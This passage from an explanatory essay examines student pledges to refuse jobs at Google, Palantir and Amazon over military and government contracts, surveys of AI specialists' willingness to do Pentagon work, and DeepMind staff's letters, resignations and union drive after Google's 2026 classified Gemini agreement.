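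But Google lost only the signers who would otherwise have joined. If there were ten of them, the loss would have matched Maven's value only if each was worth $1.5 million more to Google than the person it hired instead. Losing a hundred students could perhaps have outweighed Maven itself, but Google also hoped that Maven would lead to much larger contracts, and the loss could hardly have outweighed the whole military market.

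Headcount doesn't show, though, that Google values some recruits more than others. It might care more about losing five researchers whom its rivals also want than about losing hundreds of other applicants. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reported that researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, are so hard to replace that its human resources staff worry a great deal about departures. Her sources are union supporters, who have an interest in believing this, but their argument is plausible when applied to people who already know how Google's systems work. It is less convincing when applied to students, and nobody has reported that Google was competing for any particular signer of the pledge.

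Publicity about the pledge might also have persuaded engineers who never signed it to turn Google down. Some engineers refused recruiters that summer. IEEE Spectrum described Jackie Luo, an engineer at the payments company Square, who told a Google recruiter that she would not consider a job there, mainly because of Google's plans for a censored search engine in China but also because of its Pentagon contract. Luo thought recruiters could tell management when they were struggling to find candidates. An Amazon recruiter told Anna Geiduschek, an engineer at Dropbox, "I will run this up to leadership" after she turned Amazon down because it hosted software for Palantir, a data analysis company that works for American immigration authorities.

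This is better evidence that complaints can reach people higher up in a company than that they change anything. More than a year later, students at Harvard were still calling on Amazon to stop hosting Palantir. IEEE Spectrum found that Luo and Geiduschek seemed to be acting on their own initiative, and it did not mention the student pledge.

### What AI specialists thought of Pentagon work

A boycott is harder to sustain if plenty of other qualified people are happy to do the work. In the spring of 2020, two years after the Maven protest, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed AI specialists at American companies for *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020). Of those who answered the main question, 38 percent felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Defense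 Department, nearly 40 percent were neutral and less than a quarter were negative.

Willingness to work on a project depended heavily on its purpose. The researchers described a hypothetical contract to each respondent and varied what it was for. When the contract was for predicting extreme weather to help disaster relief in the United States, 86 percent were willing to work on it, compared with 42 percent when it was for augmented reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. Maven was closer to the headsets because analysts used its results in a military campaign, so the general figures probably overstate how many specialists would have accepted it.

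Survey respondents who disliked a project were more likely to avoid working on it or raise concerns with a superior than to resign or protest in public. A large employer can continue such a project by giving the work to someone else. The students were trying to prevent this by refusing to join the company at all, but the survey suggests that few specialists would have gone so far.

The results are shaky because only 160 people responded, about 4 percent of those invited, and just 19 of them saw the American battlefield scenario. CSET later compared them with a 2021 survey by the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, which had 1,178 responses but an even lower response rate of 1.1 percent. Most of RAND's respondents were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, but 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. RAND asked what people were comfortable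 with, which is a weaker test than asking what they would work on. Both surveys predate the spread of general-purpose AI models and Google's current Pentagon agreement, and they covered people already working in the industry, not students choosing where to apply.

### Later student pledges

Students tried the same tactic at least three more times, and each time they gathered many more signatures than the students had in 2018.

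| Target and year | Signers | Campuses | What would end the refusal | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, over Maven and military technology (2018) | About 100 | At least 10 | Leave Maven, renounce military technology and bar military use of personal data | Google had already decided to let Maven lapse; it kept other military work |
| Palantir, over immigration enforcement (2019) | More than 1,200 | 17 | Stop working for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | Palantir still works on immigration enforcement |
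| Google, over Timnit Gebru's dismissal (2021) | 719 | No figure | Explain the handling of her research and guarantee academic freedom | No known concession to the students |
| Google and Amazon, over Project Nimbus (2024) | More than 1,100 | More than 120 | End the contract with Israel | The contract continues |

The Palantir pledge gained its 1,200 signatures in ten days, according to #NoTechForICE's *Students Launch Campaign Targeting Palantir*. The campaign's list of campuses includes Stanford and Johns Hopkins, which does not appear in the surviving record of the 2018 pledge. Besides asking individuals to refuse jobs, the organizers published what Palantir paid for access to students, including $24,000 a year at Stanford and $20,000 at Berkeley, and planned protests to make universities cut these ties. Their model was the 1960s campaign against Dow Chemical, which made napalm for the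 Vietnam War. Students in that campaign physically kept recruiters off campus. A company can ignore a pledge from students who would never have applied, but losing its place at a career fair also cuts it off from undecided students.

Palantir was also a far smaller company than Google, so 1,200 refusals should have hurt it more, but it kept the work. In June 2026, *Hundreds of Stanford students walked out of their grad ceremony* (Bove, 2026) still described it as a contractor for the Trump administration's immigration enforcement.

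The 2021 pledge was about Google's treatment of its own researchers. Gebru, who had helped lead its AI ethics team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google maintained that she had resigned. In No Tech For Tyrants' *Stop the Tech-Talent Pipeline!* (2021), students promised not to work for Google until it explained to her team and the public how it had handled the paper, and committed firmly to research integrity. Google could have met these demands without giving up any revenue, but there is no record that it met them because of the pledge. In December 2020, Pichai had promised to review the circumstances of Gebru's departure, but the pledge did not prompt that promise because it had not yet appeared.

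Hannah Mieczkowski, a PhD student in communication at Stanford, told The Stanford Daily that she had declined to interview for a research internship at Google because of Gebru's dismissal. The newspaper also found that jobs at large technology companies remained very popular.

Project Nimbus is a contract worth about $1.2 billion under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Ynetnews' *US students say they won't work at Google, Amazon* reported in 2024 that more than 1,100 students had pledged not to take jobs or internships at either company until they gave up the contract. Students may have been signing since 2022, because MPower Change's *Take the Student Pledge* refers to a workers' protest "last October" that seems to be the one of October 2021.

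The demand was also much harder for Google to meet than the one about Maven. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the Nimbus contract does not allow the companies to shut down their services in Israel. To meet the Maven demand, Google only had to let an 18-month contract run out.

A larger number of signers is not evidence that a pledge had a larger effect. The totals depend on how long organizers collected names and how many campuses they reached, and they do not show how many signers had any prospect of a job at the company. The Nimbus pledge had about eleven times as many signers as the 2018 pledge but no known effect on the contract. The signers of the smallest pledge came closest to having their demands met, but only because Google's employees had already won most of the concessions the company was prepared to make.

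Some campus organizers have since tried to make refusing easier. Khan (2026), in *How Gaza Broke Big Tech's Campus Pipeline*, described a Berkeley group, STEM for Palestine, that holds career fairs for other kinds of technology work. The fairs address a weakness of the pledges, which asked students to give up well-paid jobs without offering any others, but Khan gives no figures showing that fewer graduates are joining the large companies. In June 2026, about 200 Stanford graduates walked out during Pichai's commencement speech to protest Google's work with Israel, but the walkout was not a refusal to work at Google.

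### Google's return to military work

In February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles the explicit promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In late April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". As Beatrice Nolan reported, the agreement says the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts thought this wording did not bind the Pentagon. The agreement is much broader than Maven, which covered one kind of software for one kind of video.

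Employees had tried to prevent it. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported on 27 April that hundreds of AI researchers had signed a letter asking Pichai to reject all classified work. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The letter began with about 600 signatures and later reached around 1,000, roughly a fifth of the 2018 total, although the company had grown a great deal since then.

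Current and former employees gave several reasons why they now have less influence. Laura Nolan, the engineer who had quit over Maven, said that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened workers, and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers altogether. She said Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven protest. That would matter a great deal, since the protest had started with a post on the internal platform. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the new agreement or even the letter against it.

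These explanations come from opponents of the agreement, and they fit some parts of Google better than others. Steinhorn reported that DeepMind had not had layoffs in years, for example. Google also had more to lose by refusing than it did in 2018, when only a contract worth a few million dollars was at stake. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic, a rival AI company, a "supply chain risk" after it refused similar terms, and ordered defense contractors to stop using its products. Several competitors had already accepted, so Google could argue that the military would get the technology anyway.

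Google has defended the work, telling staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider as saying in April that the company was proud to support national security alongside other leading AI and cloud companies. She said it still supported the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". In 2018, Google had ruled out AI for weapons even with human oversight.

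Several people have left over the agreement. Alex Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July, described trying to stop it from inside, including over lunch with Jeff Dean, who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported in October that the research engineer Sofia Liguori had resigned. She had stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday. After she spoke out, Google told its British staff that it would not enforce a contract clause barring them from criticizing the company after they left.

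Another DeepMind employee doubted that departures would be enough, because people at the start of their careers could fill the empty positions, according to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). If so, resignations have little effect while graduates are eager to replace those who quit, and the same is true of student pledges while experienced staff stay.

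DeepMind's British employees are now seeking more lasting leverage. In May they asked Google to recognize two unions, and AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reported that they wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the American military. On 12 November, after talks with the company failed, the unions asked a government arbitration committee to trigger a ballot covering about 1,000 staff. A recognized union could bargain for a right to refuse certain projects and might eventually call a strike, withholding the labor of people Google already depends on. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind holds that employees may negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts they work on.
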